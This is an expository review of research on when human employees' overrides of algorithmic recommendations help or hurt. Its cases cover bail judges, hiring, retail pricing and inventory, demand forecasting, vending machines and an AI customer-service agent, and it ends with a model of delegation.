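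Some judges also overreacted to recent events. After a judge heard the case of someone arrested for a homicide or another serious violent crime while on pretrial release, the judge's release rate fell by 5.4 points over the next four shifts before returning to normal. Usually a different judge had released that person, and the case reveals almost nothing about the next defendant. Low-skill judges drove the fall, with a drop of 5.6 points, while high-skill judges' release rates barely moved. Release rates fell by 10 points for non-white defendants and hardly changed for white defendants. The algorithm rated most of the additional people detained as low-risk, which would be surprising if the judges had learned to spot danger.

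Twenty-eight of the judges answered a survey about what they consider when deciding whether to require money bail. The high-skill judges and the others gave similar weight to the facts the algorithm uses. The high-skill judges were 16 percentage points more likely to put above-median weight on mental health, substance abuse and financial resources, and 19 points less likely to put it on demographic facts such as race. With so few judges, both differences are only about twice their standard errors. The survey question was about bail conditions, so it gives only indirect evidence about whom the judges chose to release.

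The high-skill judges' results have another possible explanation. These judges were about 13 points more likely to order supervision before trial and 9 points more likely to set conditions about drugs and alcohol. If supervision or treatment prevents misconduct, they may have improved the outcomes of the people they released without predicting misconduct any better. They would still be right to override the algorithm, though the reason would be that they had a better option than plain release or detention. Angelova and colleagues describe their evidence on mechanisms as suggestive, and the evidence that these judges used private information also seems only suggestive.

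### Managers who make many exceptions

Most employers can count overrides, though few can assign cases at random. *Discretion in Hiring* (Hoffman, Kahn and Li, 2015; published in the *Quarterly Journal of Economics* in 2018) used counts of overrides to study 15 firms that introduced a job test for low-skilled service workers. Managers saw applicants' test results but could still hire someone with a worse result over someone with a better one.

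Managers who make more exceptions to a hiring test should end up with better workers if they are acting on private information about applicants, and worse workers if they are acting on bias or poor judgement. Hoffman and colleagues found that, given similar applicants, managers who made many exceptions had worse hires on average, measured by how long the workers stayed. They conclude that managers often overrule the test because they are biased or mistaken, and "not only because they have superior private information".

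A manager's average can hide some good exceptions. Suppose workers hired in line with a hiring test stay for ten months on average. One manager makes 40 exceptions in 100 hires. In ten cases he knows something useful, and those workers stay for 14 months. The other 30 are people he liked, and they stay for eight. His overall average is 9.8 months, so he would do better to follow the test every time. But if exceptions were banned, the firm would also lose the ten good hires. A colleague who makes five good exceptions and five bad ones in 100 hires averages 10.1 months, so a ban would make her results worse.

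The comparison between managers therefore shows that, at the margin, more exceptions tended to go with worse hiring. It can't identify which exceptions were good, or show that no manager should make them. It also depends on managers being alike in other ways. A manager at a branch where people quit quickly may have to hire in a hurry, which could lead to both more exceptions and shorter stays, even if the exceptions did no harm. Length of stay also doesn't measure how well people work, so a manager whose talented hires soon earn promotion elsewhere would look like a poor judge of applicants.

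A high override count isn't a reliable sign of poor judgement in every setting. In the bail study, how often judges overrode the algorithm was not significantly related to how well they performed. A firm that uses override counts to decide whom to retrain should first check whether they predict results among its own staff.

### Clearing the shelves and chasing fares

People sometimes override a recommendation to pursue a goal that the system was not built to serve. In *Believing in Analytics*, Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca (2023) examined how managers at the fashion retailer Zara set prices in clearance sales. Each week, software recommended prices to maximise revenue, and one manager per country made the final decision. In the winter 2010 sale, managers accepted the recommended price in 61.0% of cases where Zara owned the country's stores, and in 46.4% where a franchise ran them.

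Franchise managers set a lower price than the software recommended in 38.5% of cases and a higher one in 15.1%. Across all countries, the median recommendation was to leave the price unchanged, but the median decision was to cut it by about 20%.

Before the software arrived, managers cut the price of anything that looked unlikely to sell out by the end of the sale, and most aimed to sell at least 90% of their stock. This can conflict with maximising revenue. Suppose a country has 100 jackets left. Pricing them at €40 would sell 70 and bring in €2,800, while pricing them at €25 would sell all 100 but bring in only €2,500.

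The managers seem to have kept following the old rule. In countries where Zara owned the stores, each extra week the stock would take to sell raised the probability of an override by 2.3%. Private information doesn't easily explain this, because the software showed managers how long the stock would last. Managers of those stores also overrode more when they had more prices to set. That fits another old habit, merging price groups to have fewer decisions to make.

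This behaviour could be called a different goal or a habit. Zara paid its managers in proportion to revenue, so they had no financial reason to prefer empty racks. Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca attribute the behaviour to attachment to the old routine and to the prominence of stock figures on the screen. The managers probably did aim to clear their stock, but that aim came from the old routine, which makes it easier to change than a goal they were paid to pursue.

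Zara then added a measure of revenue to the screen, which had no significant effect by itself. After the company also added a reference point that showed managers whether the revenue figure was good, adherence in franchise countries rose by 9.5 percentage points. The reference point contained no information about local shoppers, so a manager who had cut a price because she knew a rival was closing down would have had no reason to change her mind. The overrides that disappeared were therefore probably not informed ones. Many overrides remained, and the effect of the new screen can't show how many of them were based on something the managers knew.

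Goals can also differ because the system serves someone other than the person who uses it. Liu, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithm Aversion*, studied a large Asian ridesharing platform that advises idle drivers where to go next. Drivers were less likely to follow the advice when it conflicted with their own experience of that place at that time of day or with what other drivers were doing. They copied other drivers less as they gained experience and as the advice worked out well for them.

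The title calls this algorithm aversion, but it only counts as aversion in the sense used here if the algorithm's accuracy doesn't explain it. A driver who has waited outside the stadium on twenty quiet Tuesdays may know something about Tuesday demand that the algorithm has missed. Drivers may also have a financial reason to ignore the advice. The platform designed its advice to make the whole system more efficient, so it may send a driver to a suburb where riders are waiting even if she would earn more downtown. If she expects to earn $14 in the next hour in the suburb and $18 downtown, she has a good reason to stay, even if the forecast of suburban demand is accurate.

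The influence of other drivers looks more like distrust, or at least uncertainty, although a crowd of waiting drivers can also be a sign that fares are good. Good results made drivers more willing to use the algorithm, which suggests that they were partly learning how far to trust it rather than acting on a fixed dislike of algorithms. One could separate the explanations by comparing the earnings of drivers who rejected the advice with those of similar drivers who followed it at the same place and time. If those who rejected it earned more, the platform would have a problem with its incentives or its forecasts, and telling drivers to trust the algorithm would not solve it.

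### Cases the model cannot tell apart

A more direct test is whether a person's judgement predicts anything that the model's data do not. Suppose two patients have identical chest X-rays, and a doctor correctly says that one has a collapsed lung and the other doesn't. She could have guessed, but if she does better than chance over many such pairs, she is probably using information that the images do not show. *Auditing for Human Expertise* (2023) turned this idea into a statistical test and applied it to emergency doctors who assess patients with gastrointestinal bleeding. The doctors used information that a standard risk score lacked, even though algorithms could outperform them overall.

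Identical X-rays are rare, so Alur, Raghavan and Shah (2024), in *Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction*, look for cases that are alike as far as the available models can tell. Let $\mathcal F$ be the set of models that an organisation could realistically use. A group of cases $S$ counts as indistinguishable if, for every model $f$ in that set,

$$|\operatorname{Cov}(f(X), Y \mid X \in S)| \le \alpha,$$

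where $\alpha$ is a small number. Covariance is positive when two quantities tend to rise together and zero when there is no straight-line relationship between them. Within such a group, then, no model's predictions are much use for saying which cases will turn out higher. The test is whether the expert's own predictions, $\hat Y$, still rise and fall with the outcomes.

An organisation can use the same calculation to decide how much weight to give the expert's judgement. Suppose the software predicts sales of 120 bottles for each of 200 product-weeks, and no available model can predict which of them will sell more. The manager forecast 140 bottles for half of them and 100 for the other half. If sales averaged 130 and 110, she was right about the direction but exaggerated the difference by a factor of two. A regression of sales on her forecasts within this group would give a corrected forecast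 of 60 + 0.5 × her forecast, or 130 and 110 bottles. If sales averaged 120 in both halves, the regression would give her forecasts no weight and leave the prediction at 120.

Alur and colleagues fit a separate regression of this kind in each group. The expert's judgement therefore counts where it has proved informative and drops out where it has not, which is what naive advice weighting fails to do. They also prove how much this gains. With outcomes and predictions on a scale from 0 to 1, the regression's average squared error in a group is lower than that of any model in $\mathcal F$ by at least

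$$4\operatorname{Cov}(Y,\hat Y)^2 - 2\alpha.$$

The 4 arises because regressing on $\hat Y$ reduces squared error by the squared covariance divided by the variance of $\hat Y$, and the variance of a variable between 0 and 1 is at most 1/4.

In a test of the method on 500 chest X-rays, three radiologists were no better overall than eight leading models at detecting a partly or fully collapsed lung. But all eight models predicted the condition for 148 patients, 29.6% of the total, and within this group the models couldn't distinguish the patients who had it from those who didn't. The radiologists partly could. One of them correctly identified 84.0% of the patients in this group who had the condition and 42.9% of those who didn't.

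In this group, the gain comes from combining the radiologist's judgment with the models' answers rather than letting the radiologist overrule them. The percentages imply that 106 of the 148 patients had the condition and 42 did not. The radiologist correctly cleared 18 healthy patients but also cleared 17 sick ones, so replacing the models' answers with the radiologist's would have fixed 18 mistakes and introduced 17. The chance of a collapsed lung was 72% for the whole group, 79% when the radiologist also saw one and 49% when the radiologist did not. A hospital could use that difference to decide whom to examine again.

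That gain may be overstated. The correct answers were the majority view of five other radiologists, and the three being tested may have agreed with them partly because radiologists share habits in reading scans. A different type of scan, or the patient's later history, would have been a more independent standard.

Passing the test also doesn't prove that someone has private information. The radiologists saw only the images the models saw, so their advantage in those 148 cases came from skill. Alur and colleagues say that an expert may pass because she has extra information, because she uses a rule outside the set of models $\mathcal F$, or both. A larger $\mathcal F$ makes skill a less likely explanation because it includes more ways of using the shared data.

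Another of their experiments comes closer to testing private information. People looked at photographs of groups who had attempted an escape-room puzzle and guessed which groups had escaped. The algorithm received 33 features of each photograph, such as the number of people and their ages. It was right 72.2% of the time, compared with 67.3% for the best set of human participants. Yet among photographs to which the algorithm gave similar scores, people's guesses still helped to predict who had escaped. They could see details that the 33 features left out, and some of these evidently helped them guess.

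An employer could run the same test on its own records if it kept the model's prediction, the employee's own prediction and the outcome for every case. It would need to collect the employee's prediction even when she didn't want to override the model. The test assumes that decisions don't affect which outcomes appear in the data, so a court, for example, would first have to deal with the missing outcomes of detained defendants. It also assumes that conditions stay broadly the same, and a new competitor nearby could make last year's weights misleading.

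The number of cases is likely to be the harder limit. A manager who makes hundreds of forecasts a month could soon learn whether her judgement adds anything for fresh fish or soft drinks. But if she hears of only two festivals a year, even a decade won't give her enough cases to test her judgement about festivals. The chain could pool all its managers' festival forecasts to learn whether their judgement helps as a group, but this wouldn't show whether hers does.

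## What overrides have gained and cost firms

If the supermarket chain pooled its managers' festival forecasts, it could learn whether they were more accurate than the model's, but not whether overriding the model made money. The fourth premise of an informed override was that the expected gain exceeds the cost of deviating. A firm can test this by randomly allowing some overrides and blocking others, then comparing the profits. A few retailers have run such experiments, and overrides raised profits in some and lowered them in others.

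### Car parts flagged for removal

FM magazine's *How human intervention can improve predictive analytics' performance* describes a car-parts retailer that supplies nearly half a million different parts but can fit only about 25,000 in an average store. Drivers rarely wait for a back order, so a missing part usually means a lost sale. A part nobody wants can sit on the shelf for years.

*Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants' Discretionary Power* (Kesavan and Kushwaha, 2020) tested overrides at an American retailer of this kind. The retailer's software forecast demand for each part in each store from local car registrations, the weather and the part's sales history, and flagged weak sellers for removal. The company's buyers ("merchants" in the study) rejected more than half of these recommendations and kept the parts, according to George Mason University's *In an Algorithmic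 Workplace, How Can Humans Excel?* (2021).

The trial lasted 12 months and involved more than 30,000 parts, but the main comparison covered the 4,397 that the software had flagged in at least 30 stores. For each of these, the retailer followed the software in a random 15% of the stores and the merchants in the rest. Because each part appeared on both sides of the comparison, differences between parts can't explain the result.

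Overrides reduced profitability by 5.77% on average. But they raised it by more than 23% on growth-stage parts, which are new to the market. The losses came from mature and declining parts, which made up the vast majority of the range.

The average therefore depends heavily on what the retailer sells. If growth-stage parts accounted for 5% of the profit at stake, overrides must have reduced profit on the other parts by about 7.3% to produce the overall loss of 5.77%. With the same effect on each group, overrides would have broken even at a retailer that earned about a quarter of its profit from growth-stage parts.

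Merchants may know more than the software about new parts because of how car warranties work. While a car is under warranty, its owner usually takes it to a dealership, which gets parts from the original manufacturers. An independent retailer sells few of those parts at first, so its software has little sales history to forecast from. The manufacturers can see what the dealerships are ordering, and Kesavan and Kushwaha learned from interviews that merchants and suppliers often exchange this kind of information. A merchant who hears that dealerships are already replacing many alternators on a three-year-old model has a good reason to keep that alternator in stock.

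The experiment doesn't prove that these conversations produced the gain. Sales of a growth-stage part are likely to rise, so its past sales understate its value, and a rule to keep every such part might have earned some of the same profit without any merchants. Some of the merchants' advantage may have come from correcting this error in the model rather than from private information.

### Changing the forecast instead of the decision

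*Profit Implications of Judgmental Adjustments to Forecast Inputs* (Kesavan, Kushwaha and Steele, 2025) describes a later experiment at a spare-parts chain, in which merchants could change the forecasts that went into an inventory algorithm. Their changes raised profits by 4.92% on average compared with leaving everything to the software. The data covered 17,476 products and 24 merchants.

Any change to a forecast can add noise as well as information. If $\varepsilon$ is the algorithm's error (its forecast minus true demand) and $\eta$ is the merchant's change, the variance of the new error is

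$$\operatorname{Var}(\varepsilon+\eta) = \operatorname{Var}(\varepsilon) + \operatorname{Var}(\eta) + 2\operatorname{Cov}(\varepsilon,\eta).$$

The change reduces the variance only if $\operatorname{Cov}(\varepsilon,\eta) < -\tfrac12 \operatorname{Var}(\eta)$. Merchants have to lower forecasts that are too high and raise those that are too low, reliably enough to make up for the noise they add. This is the earlier rule about how far to move a forecast, averaged over many products. Kesavan and colleagues report in their web appendix that the merchants' changes added 2,361 to the variance, while the covariance term removed 4,130. These figures imply that when merchants changed a forecast by ten units, the right change was nearly nine on average.

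Growth-stage products again stood out. The merchants' changes reduced the average squared error of forecasts for these products from 5.98 to 2.35, on a scale adjusted for the number of stores. For established products, the error barely changed, from 2.26 to 2.25. But only 521 products, about 3% of the total, were in the growth stage.

Profits did not always rise with forecast accuracy. The merchants' changes were worth more on parts from large suppliers than on parts from small ones, although they did not significantly improve accuracy for either group. This may be partly because a forecast affects profit only when it changes what a store stocks, and some stocking mistakes cost far more than others. The top fifth of products by gross margin accounted for 97% of the total benefit, but they also brought in 83% of the gross margin, which explains much of the concentration. The merchants' changes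 reduced profit on some low-margin products.

Merchants lost money in the first experiment and made money in the second, where they changed an input and left the stocking decision to the algorithm. Leaving the decision to the algorithm might have prevented some mistakes, but the two experiments differ in too many other ways to show that this explains the results. The first covered only parts that the software had flagged for removal, for example, so it mostly tested merchants' judgement about slow sellers. And in the inventory tests by Baek and colleagues, a language model did better when it adjusted the orders than when it estimated the inputs.

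### Discounts at Zalando

Zalando, a European online fashion retailer, uses an algorithm to set prices by default. Each week the algorithm predicts demand for every product in every country at 15 discount levels, then chooses discounts of up to 70% to maximise profit while meeting a revenue target. Category managers, who specialise in areas such as men's outdoor sportswear, can override its prices, but only to lower them. *Human-Machine Interactions in Pricing* (Huelden, Jascisens and colleagues, 2024) reports that these overrides affected about 7% of daily prices and 15% of revenue during the period it examined.

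Zalando was wary of blocking overrides that might be making money, so the researchers began with those that looked worst. The company's software could predict a product's profit margin at both the manager's price and the algorithm's. The researchers ranked the overrides by the difference and took the half in which the manager's price looked worst against the algorithm's. This left 32,897 products in 12 countries.

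For 15 days, Zalando blocked these overrides for a randomly chosen group of products and allowed them for the rest. The category managers didn't know about the experiment, so they couldn't react to it. The second experiment lasted 13 days, covered about 650,000 products in eight countries, and blocked every override in the treatment group, whatever its rank. The table shows the effects on products that had an override to block.

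| Overrides that Zalando blocked | Price | Revenue | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment: lower-ranked half | +30% | −60% | +237% |
| Second experiment: all | +14% | −38% | −13% (not significant) |
| Second experiment: lower-ranked half | +14% | −21% | +11% (not significant) |
| Second experiment: higher-ranked half | +14% | −51% | −32% |

If the managers' discounts left almost no margin, the algorithm's higher price can reduce revenue by more than half while more than doubling profit. Suppose a jacket costs Zalando €19 and a manager cuts its price to €20. If 100 people buy it, revenue is €2,000 and profit is €100. At the algorithm's price of €26, only 35 people buy it, so revenue falls to €910, but profit rises to €245.

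The example also shows why the 237% figure is fragile, since a modest gain in euros is a huge percentage when the original profit is close to zero. In the second experiment, the lower-ranked half of the overrides were the same kind as all those in the first, yet blocking them raised profit by only 11%, with a margin of error of about 19 points. Huelden and colleagues attribute the lack of statistical significance to the smaller sample, but that doesn't explain why the estimate was so much lower. The countries and products also differed, and either might have mattered.

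Both experiments were also short for a business that sells by season. In the example, the higher price leaves 65 more jackets in the warehouse. Category managers sometimes discount products because they see too much stock building up, and two weeks is too short to learn what the leftover jackets would eventually sell for.

The managers' overrides always applied the same discount in every country, so good information about one market could lead to a bad price in another. A manager may be right that a raincoat has gone out of fashion in Spain, but a 40% discount across Europe also needlessly lowers the price in Sweden, where the raincoat is still selling well. When Zalando blocked the overrides, discounts on the same product varied more from country to country. Uniform discounts do save managers a great deal of work, since the average product category contains about 39,000 products.

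The higher-ranked overrides are more puzzling because the software that ranks them doesn't have the managers' private information, so it is unclear how its ranking could identify the good ones. Huelden and colleagues point to the limits Zalando places on its algorithm, such as a maximum price change from one week to the next. Zalando sets these limits because forecasts are least reliable for prices far from those it has tried before.

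Suppose a dress is 20% off and the algorithm can add at most ten points a week. The algorithm predicts a higher profit at 50% off than at 30%, but it can go only to 30%. A category manager who has seen the style disappear from the shops sets the discount at 50%, and her override ranks near the top because of that predicted profit. Her observation gives the company a second reason to believe a forecast it was too cautious to act on alone.

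If this explanation is right, the best overrides at Zalando had little in common with the broken leg, because the managers mostly agreed with the model's forecast and went beyond a limit on the action. Loosening the limits might have captured part of the gain without overrides, although it would also have let through the mistakes the limits are meant to prevent. Huelden and colleagues believe that this mechanism explains their results but did not test it separately.

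### Adjusting demand forecasts

Firms often keep the original demand forecast, the adjusted one and the eventual sales, so researchers can check without an experiment whether people improve the forecasts. In *Effective forecasting and judgmental adjustments*, Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues (2009) collected more than 60,000 such forecasts from four companies that used statistical forecasting software. In three of the companies, the planners' adjustments improved accuracy on average. Large adjustments helped more than small ones, which often made forecasts worse. Downward adjustments helped much more often than upward ones.

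*Good and Bad Judgment in Forecasting* (Fildes and Goodwin, 2007), an earlier article about the same four companies, reports that planners adjusted 75% of the forecasts on average, and 91% at a food manufacturer. At the three companies other than the retailer, the adjustments reduced the average percentage error by 3.6 points. More than a third of the upward adjustments went in the wrong direction. If those three companies had allowed only downward adjustments, the error would have fallen by more than 20 points.

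Fildes and Goodwin think that large adjustments do better because planners tend to make them only with good information. A planner who doubles a forecast can expect awkward questions if she is wrong. Planners often seemed to make small adjustments to show that they were doing their job. The upward ones also suffered from optimism, some of it picked up from colleagues in sales and marketing.

Downward adjustments may also look good because they can limit sales. If a planner cuts a forecast from 120 bottles to 80 and the firm then stocks only 80, it can't sell more than 80 however many customers come. The adjustment will look accurate even if it caused a shortage. This doesn't explain why planners so often raised forecasts that they should have lowered, but it may exaggerate the difference between upward and downward adjustments.

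Upward adjustments more than doubled the retailer's average forecast error, from 32% to 65%, but its planners were often setting stock targets rather than predicting average sales. They raised the forecast to the amount of stock that would be enough in all but the busiest weeks, much as the lemonade formula turned a forecast of 120 bottles into a stock target of 140. A sensible stock target is higher than average sales, so the difference counts as error when the target is judged as a forecast. The practice still caused problems, because other managers could mistake the target for a forecast, and nobody had worked out how often the shop should be willing to run out.

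Adjustments also take time. The pharmaceutical company in the study held 17 forecast review meetings a month, which used about 80 hours of managers' time. Because the firm pays for that time, it loses money on an adjustment that leaves accuracy unchanged.

The most extensive recent analysis, *Forecast value added in demand planning* (Fildes, Goodwin and De Baets, 2025), is less favourable to planners. It combined about 147,000 forecasts from six studies and found that adjustments improved accuracy and reduced bias for only just over half of products. Large downward adjustments again did best. There was only weak evidence that planners made effective use of relevant information the algorithm lacked. More often, they seemed to respond to irrelevant or less informative cues.

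That is a bigger problem for the argument from private information than an average loss would be, because it concerns why planners made the adjustments. Still, a record of forecasts and sales doesn't include everything a planner knew, so an analyst who finds no sign of good information may have missed it.

### Store orders, vending machines and hotel rooms

Measures of forecast accuracy don't capture some of the costs of stock control. The supermarket managers in *Ordering Behavior in Retail Stores and Implications for Automated Replenishment* (2010) seem to have improved on their ordering system by allowing for the work of handling goods. Their changes also varied with demand uncertainty and with errors in the system's seasonal pattern, so they may have been correcting some of its predictions too. The evidence comes from regressions on ordinary orders, without random assignment.

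Other store managers used their discretion in the wrong places. *The Value of Auto-Replenishment*, a 2022 seminar paper, describes managers who departed most from an automated ordering system where its forecasts were most precise. They tended to follow the system where demand was hard to predict and their own judgement would have been most valuable. People may turn to software when a task feels difficult, but whatever makes the task feel difficult can also make the software do badly at it.

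In Tokyo, the economist Kohei Kawaguchi tested an algorithm that chose which drinks to put in each vending machine every week. Simulations suggested that it would raise revenue. In the field it didn't, because the workers who filled the machines mostly didn't follow it (Hong Kong University of Science and Technology [HKUST], 2023). The workers had an incentive to increase sales, but said they ignored the advice mainly because it meant extra work (HKUST, 2022).

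The objection to the extra work may have been sound if swapping drinks took long enough. But because so few workers followed the algorithm, the experiment can't show how much their refusals cost the firm. The only estimate of the missed revenue comes from the simulations, which left out the work of swapping drinks.

In *A Simple Solution to Improving Human Supervision of Algorithms*, Zhao, Han and colleagues (2026) report a larger experiment in China with a company that runs more than 59,000 smart vending machines and uses AI to help restock them. They randomly assigned 553 workers to have no overrides, free overrides, or a limit of two downward overrides per machine. Free overrides reduced inventory by 1.95% and sales by 1.19%.

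Whether the smaller inventory was worth the lost sales depends on margins and storage costs. A machine that holds ¥1,000 of stock and sells ¥1,000 of goods a week at a 30% margin would lose about ¥3.60 of profit a week. If holding stock costs 25% of its value a year, the smaller inventory would save about ¥0.09 a week. Less spoilage or quicker restocking would add to the saving, but they would have to add about ¥3.50 a week to make up the difference.

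With the limit of two overrides, inventory fell by 1.28% and sales did not fall. Workers chose better products to override when they couldn't override as many as they wanted. The benefits were largest for growth-stage products, experienced workers, and products that gave workers a stronger incentive.

According to Huelden and colleagues, Garcia, Tolvanen and Wagner (2023) found that hotel managers' private information, real or imagined, did not necessarily lead to better room prices than those an algorithm recommended. They used observational data and emphasised that human decisions can be slow and costly. If a manager takes three days to approve a higher price for a concert weekend, she may already have sold half the rooms at the old price, so the delay costs the hotel money even if her final price is right.

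### Taking over from an AI agent

In customer service, an override can mean taking over the whole task. In August 2024, Alibaba tested an AI agent, built on a large language model, that handled routine customer chats on its shopping site Taobao. Workers watched the AI's chats and could step in, while handling other chats themselves. In *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compared 302 workers who had the AI with 345 who did not, over 17 days. Only about 6% of the 680,676 chats in the study were the routine kind that the AI could handle.

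In those routine chats, the AI and its supervisors together were about 17% faster than workers alone, but customer ratings fell by 0.41 points on a five-point scale. Customers were not significantly more likely to come back with the same problem.

To see when human intervention helped, Wang and colleagues matched each AI-started chat with a similar one that a worker had handled throughout. The table shows how the AI-started chats differed from their matches.

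| Who or what triggered the takeover | Share of AI chats | Duration | Repeat contacts | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring software, because the problem was beyond the AI | 44% | +19% | No clear change | No clear change |
| Monitoring software, because the customer was frustrated | 9% | +41% | +6 points | −0.93 |
| The worker, before the software raised an alert | 12% | +10% | −3 points (weak evidence) | −0.52 |
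| Nobody; the AI finished alone | 35% | −65% | No clear change | −0.86 |

Workers could repair a technical failure, though it took some time. They had much less success with customers who were already frustrated. In those chats they also sent fewer messages and made less effort to find information or offer solutions, perhaps because they thought they couldn't win the customer back. When workers took over on their own initiative, they usually did so earlier, when the customer was less upset.

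The evidence that firms should encourage workers to step in early is weaker than the evidence for the AI's overall effect. Wang and colleagues think timing is central, but Alibaba assigned workers to the AI at random and did not randomise which chats went wrong. A customer who loses patience with an AI might also have lost patience with a person. The comparison of early and late takeovers matched chats on twelve characteristics of the chat, the customer and the worker, but these did not include the customer's temper before the chat began, which was not recorded.

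Pay may also have mattered. Alibaba paid for routine chats by volume and gave a quality bonus only for other chats, so workers had little financial reason to spend longer on an angry customer with a routine problem. But it paid for routine chats this way with or without the AI, so pay can't by itself explain why ratings were lower with the AI. The AI dates from 2024, so the share of chats it couldn't finish is probably a poor guide to current systems.

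The AI also improved the other chats, which workers handled from start to finish. Ratings rose by 0.09 points, and chats became about 2% shorter. Workers with the AI switched away from these chats less often. Leaving routine cases to a system can thus improve the cases that staff keep, and a count of good and bad overrides would not include this benefit.

### Removing managers' discretion in Peru

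In 2023, Peru's environmental enforcement agency used an algorithm to assign legal cases to analysts, leaving no discretion to the team managers who had previously assigned them. Ferreira and Cermeño León (2026), in *Automated Assignment and Bureaucrat Productivity*, randomly divided 95 analysts between the two methods. About 40% of the cases assigned by managers finished on time. Using the algorithm lowered this share by about five percentage points, with no measurable change in fines or appeals.

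Managers knew things that the agency's data did not record, such as which analysts wrote well and which were reliable under pressure. They tended to give complex cases to experienced analysts. The algorithm balanced workloads, and it had drawn up its lists before the agency hired 34 of the analysts, so it could hardly have used those analysts' strengths.

The evidence is only suggestive. A test that repeatedly reshuffled the analysts between groups gave a 7% chance of a difference this large if assignment had no effect. Managers also oversaw fewer analysts than usual, which may have helped them assign cases more carefully. Because the algorithm took over completely, the experiment doesn't show how managers would have done if they could see and change its lists.

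### What the profitable overrides had in common

The evidence for overrides is most consistent for new products. Growth-stage overrides did better in both car-parts experiments and in the Chinese vending machines, so the pattern is unlikely to be an accident of one retailer's data. *Introducing Human Discretion to Predictive Analytics* reports that managers at a large retailer improved forecasts when historical data were limited or uncertainty was high, but did harm when stakeholders pressured them or their incentives were badly aligned. In each setting, the model had little historical data and the employee had, or could have had, another source of information.

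Being selective often helped but was not essential. Planners needed nerve to make large adjustments, and vending workers had to choose because of the limit of two. But merchants in the 2025 car-parts experiment changed about 80% of the forecasts for established products and still raised profit overall. Their changes were close to the right size, which matters more than how many they made.

Whether an override raises or lowers the algorithm's figure doesn't, in general, predict whether it will help. Downward changes did well in demand forecasting, but Zalando's managers, who could only lower prices, lost money on some of their changes, and vending workers who freely cut restocking quantities reduced sales. Lowering a forecast may work because it counters the sales department's optimism, but that reason doesn't apply to discounting a product or half-filling a machine.

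Average losses do not refute the argument from private information, because a poor average can include some good overrides, as it could for the hiring managers. A firm may do better to ban overrides than to allow them all, even though some meet all four premises.

An average loss does show that an employee's wish to override isn't enough evidence that she has a good reason. It would also count against the narrower argument for overriding on private information if overrides kept losing money where employees seemed most likely to know more than the model. Overrides made money when this was tested using the product life cycle, but in the forecasting data Fildes, Goodwin and De Baets found little sign that planners used what they knew.

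The argument therefore still holds, but the profits are less direct evidence for it than they seem, because none of these experiments recorded what employees knew before they overrode the system. One merchant might keep a new alternator because a supplier called, and another because she never likes to remove a new part. Both add the same amount to profit, but only the first has private information and would know when to remove a new part.

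## Who should have the last word

An employer setting a policy on overrides knows as little as the researchers did about what her staff know, so she can't approve only the informed overrides. She has to decide in advance how much discretion to give staff.

She could ban overrides, as Peru's enforcement agency did with case assignments, or allow them freely. Between those extremes, she could allow them only in certain cases or by certain people, or give each person a limited number.

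### Four rules for the same hundred overrides

Suppose one proposed override in five gains the firm £50 and the others lose it £15 each. Out of 100 proposals, the 20 good ones gain £1,000 and the 80 bad ones lose £1,200. Free discretion therefore loses an average of £2 per override, so a ban would be better. It would beat a ban only if more than about 23% of the proposals were good.

Suppose the employer has a screen that stops half of the bad overrides and a tenth of the good ones. The remaining 18 good overrides gain £900 and the remaining 40 bad ones lose £600, so the same staff with the same knowledge now gain £3 per proposed override. The table compares this with other rules.

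| Rule | Good overrides made | Bad overrides made | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No overrides | 0 | 0 | £0 |
| Free overrides | 20 | 80 | −£200 |
| A screen on every proposal | 18 | 40 | +£300 |
| Overrides only by the better of two employees | 16 | 34 | +£290 |
| A limit of 20, chosen well | 12 | 8 | +£480 |
| A limit of 20, chosen at random | 4 | 16 | −£40 |

With these figures, even a crude screen is better than banning overrides, as long as a bad override is less than 83% as likely to get through as a good one. Asking employees for a fact that someone else could confirm, such as the council's letter about the road, might be enough. Zalando's profit ranking worked as a screen in its larger experiment.

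The £3 gain can easily be lost, though. If a supervisor paid £18 an hour spends ten minutes on each proposal, the cost of checking cancels the gain. Staff may also learn which reasons get approved, and once three quarters of the bad overrides get through, the losses again equal the gains.

Restricting overrides to certain people requires knowing who is good at them. Judges in the bail study showed lasting differences in skill, but measuring those differences took nearly 38,000 cases. Limiting the number of overrides doesn't require such data, but it works only if people can tell their better overrides from their worse ones. If they can't, a limit reduces the loss from overrides but doesn't produce a gain.

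### Delegating to someone with different aims

The example treats bad overrides as mistakes. An employee may also reason correctly but want something different from what the employer wants. Xu (2024), in *Persuasion, Delegation, and Private Information in Algorithm-Assisted Decisions*, works out when an employer should still let such a person decide. The result rests on these premises:

1. There are two possible outcomes, such as repaying a loan or defaulting, and two possible actions, such as lending or refusing.
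2. The employer and the employee both see the algorithm's prediction. The employee also receives private news. The employer knows how informative such news tends to be, but doesn't see it.
3. Each of them wants to act once the probability passes a certain threshold. The two thresholds may differ, and both people know them.
4. The employer can't align their aims by paying the employee according to results.
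5. The employee combines the prediction with the news correctly.
6. After seeing the prediction, the employer either takes the decision herself or hands it over.

Let $\bar\mu_P$ be the employer's threshold and $\bar\mu_A$ the employee's. Let $\mu_0$ be the probability after bad news and $\mu_1$ the probability after good news. Xu proves that delegation is strictly better for the employer if and only if

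$$\mu_0 < \{\bar\mu_P, \bar\mu_A\} < \mu_1,$$

which means that both thresholds lie between the two probabilities. In that case, the news changes what the employee does, and the employer would make the same choice if she knew what he knows.

Suppose a bank earns £40 on a repaid loan and loses £60 on a default, so it gains from lending when the chance of repayment is above 60%. The branch manager, who takes the blame for defaults, wants at least 75%. The algorithm gives an applicant an 80% chance, so the bank would expect to make £20 by lending. The table shows what it would make by leaving the decision to managers with different amounts of private information.

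| What the manager can learn | Chance after good news | Chance after bad news | Bank's expected profit if he decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very little | 82% | 78% | £20.00 |
| A moderate amount | 86% | 70% | £16.25 |
| A lot | 95% | 50% | £23.33 |

A manager who learns very little lends regardless of what he hears, so delegating to him changes nothing. A manager who learns a moderate amount refuses when the chance of repayment drops to 70%, although the bank would still want to lend. A well-informed manager refuses only when it drops to 50%, and the bank would refuse then too. Up to a point, therefore, delegating to a better-informed employee can be worse.

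Xu also derives a simpler test. Delegation can help only if the gap between $\mu_0$ and $\mu_1$ is wider than the gap between the two thresholds, which is 15 points here. Passing this test isn't enough, however. The news that the manager in the middle row receives can move the probability by 16 points, but 70% lies between the bank's threshold and his own.

A difference between the manager's aims and the bank's does no harm if it never changes the decision. If the well-informed manager required a 90% chance of repayment, the bank would still make £23.33 by delegating to him. If he required 96%, he would refuse everyone and the bank would make nothing.

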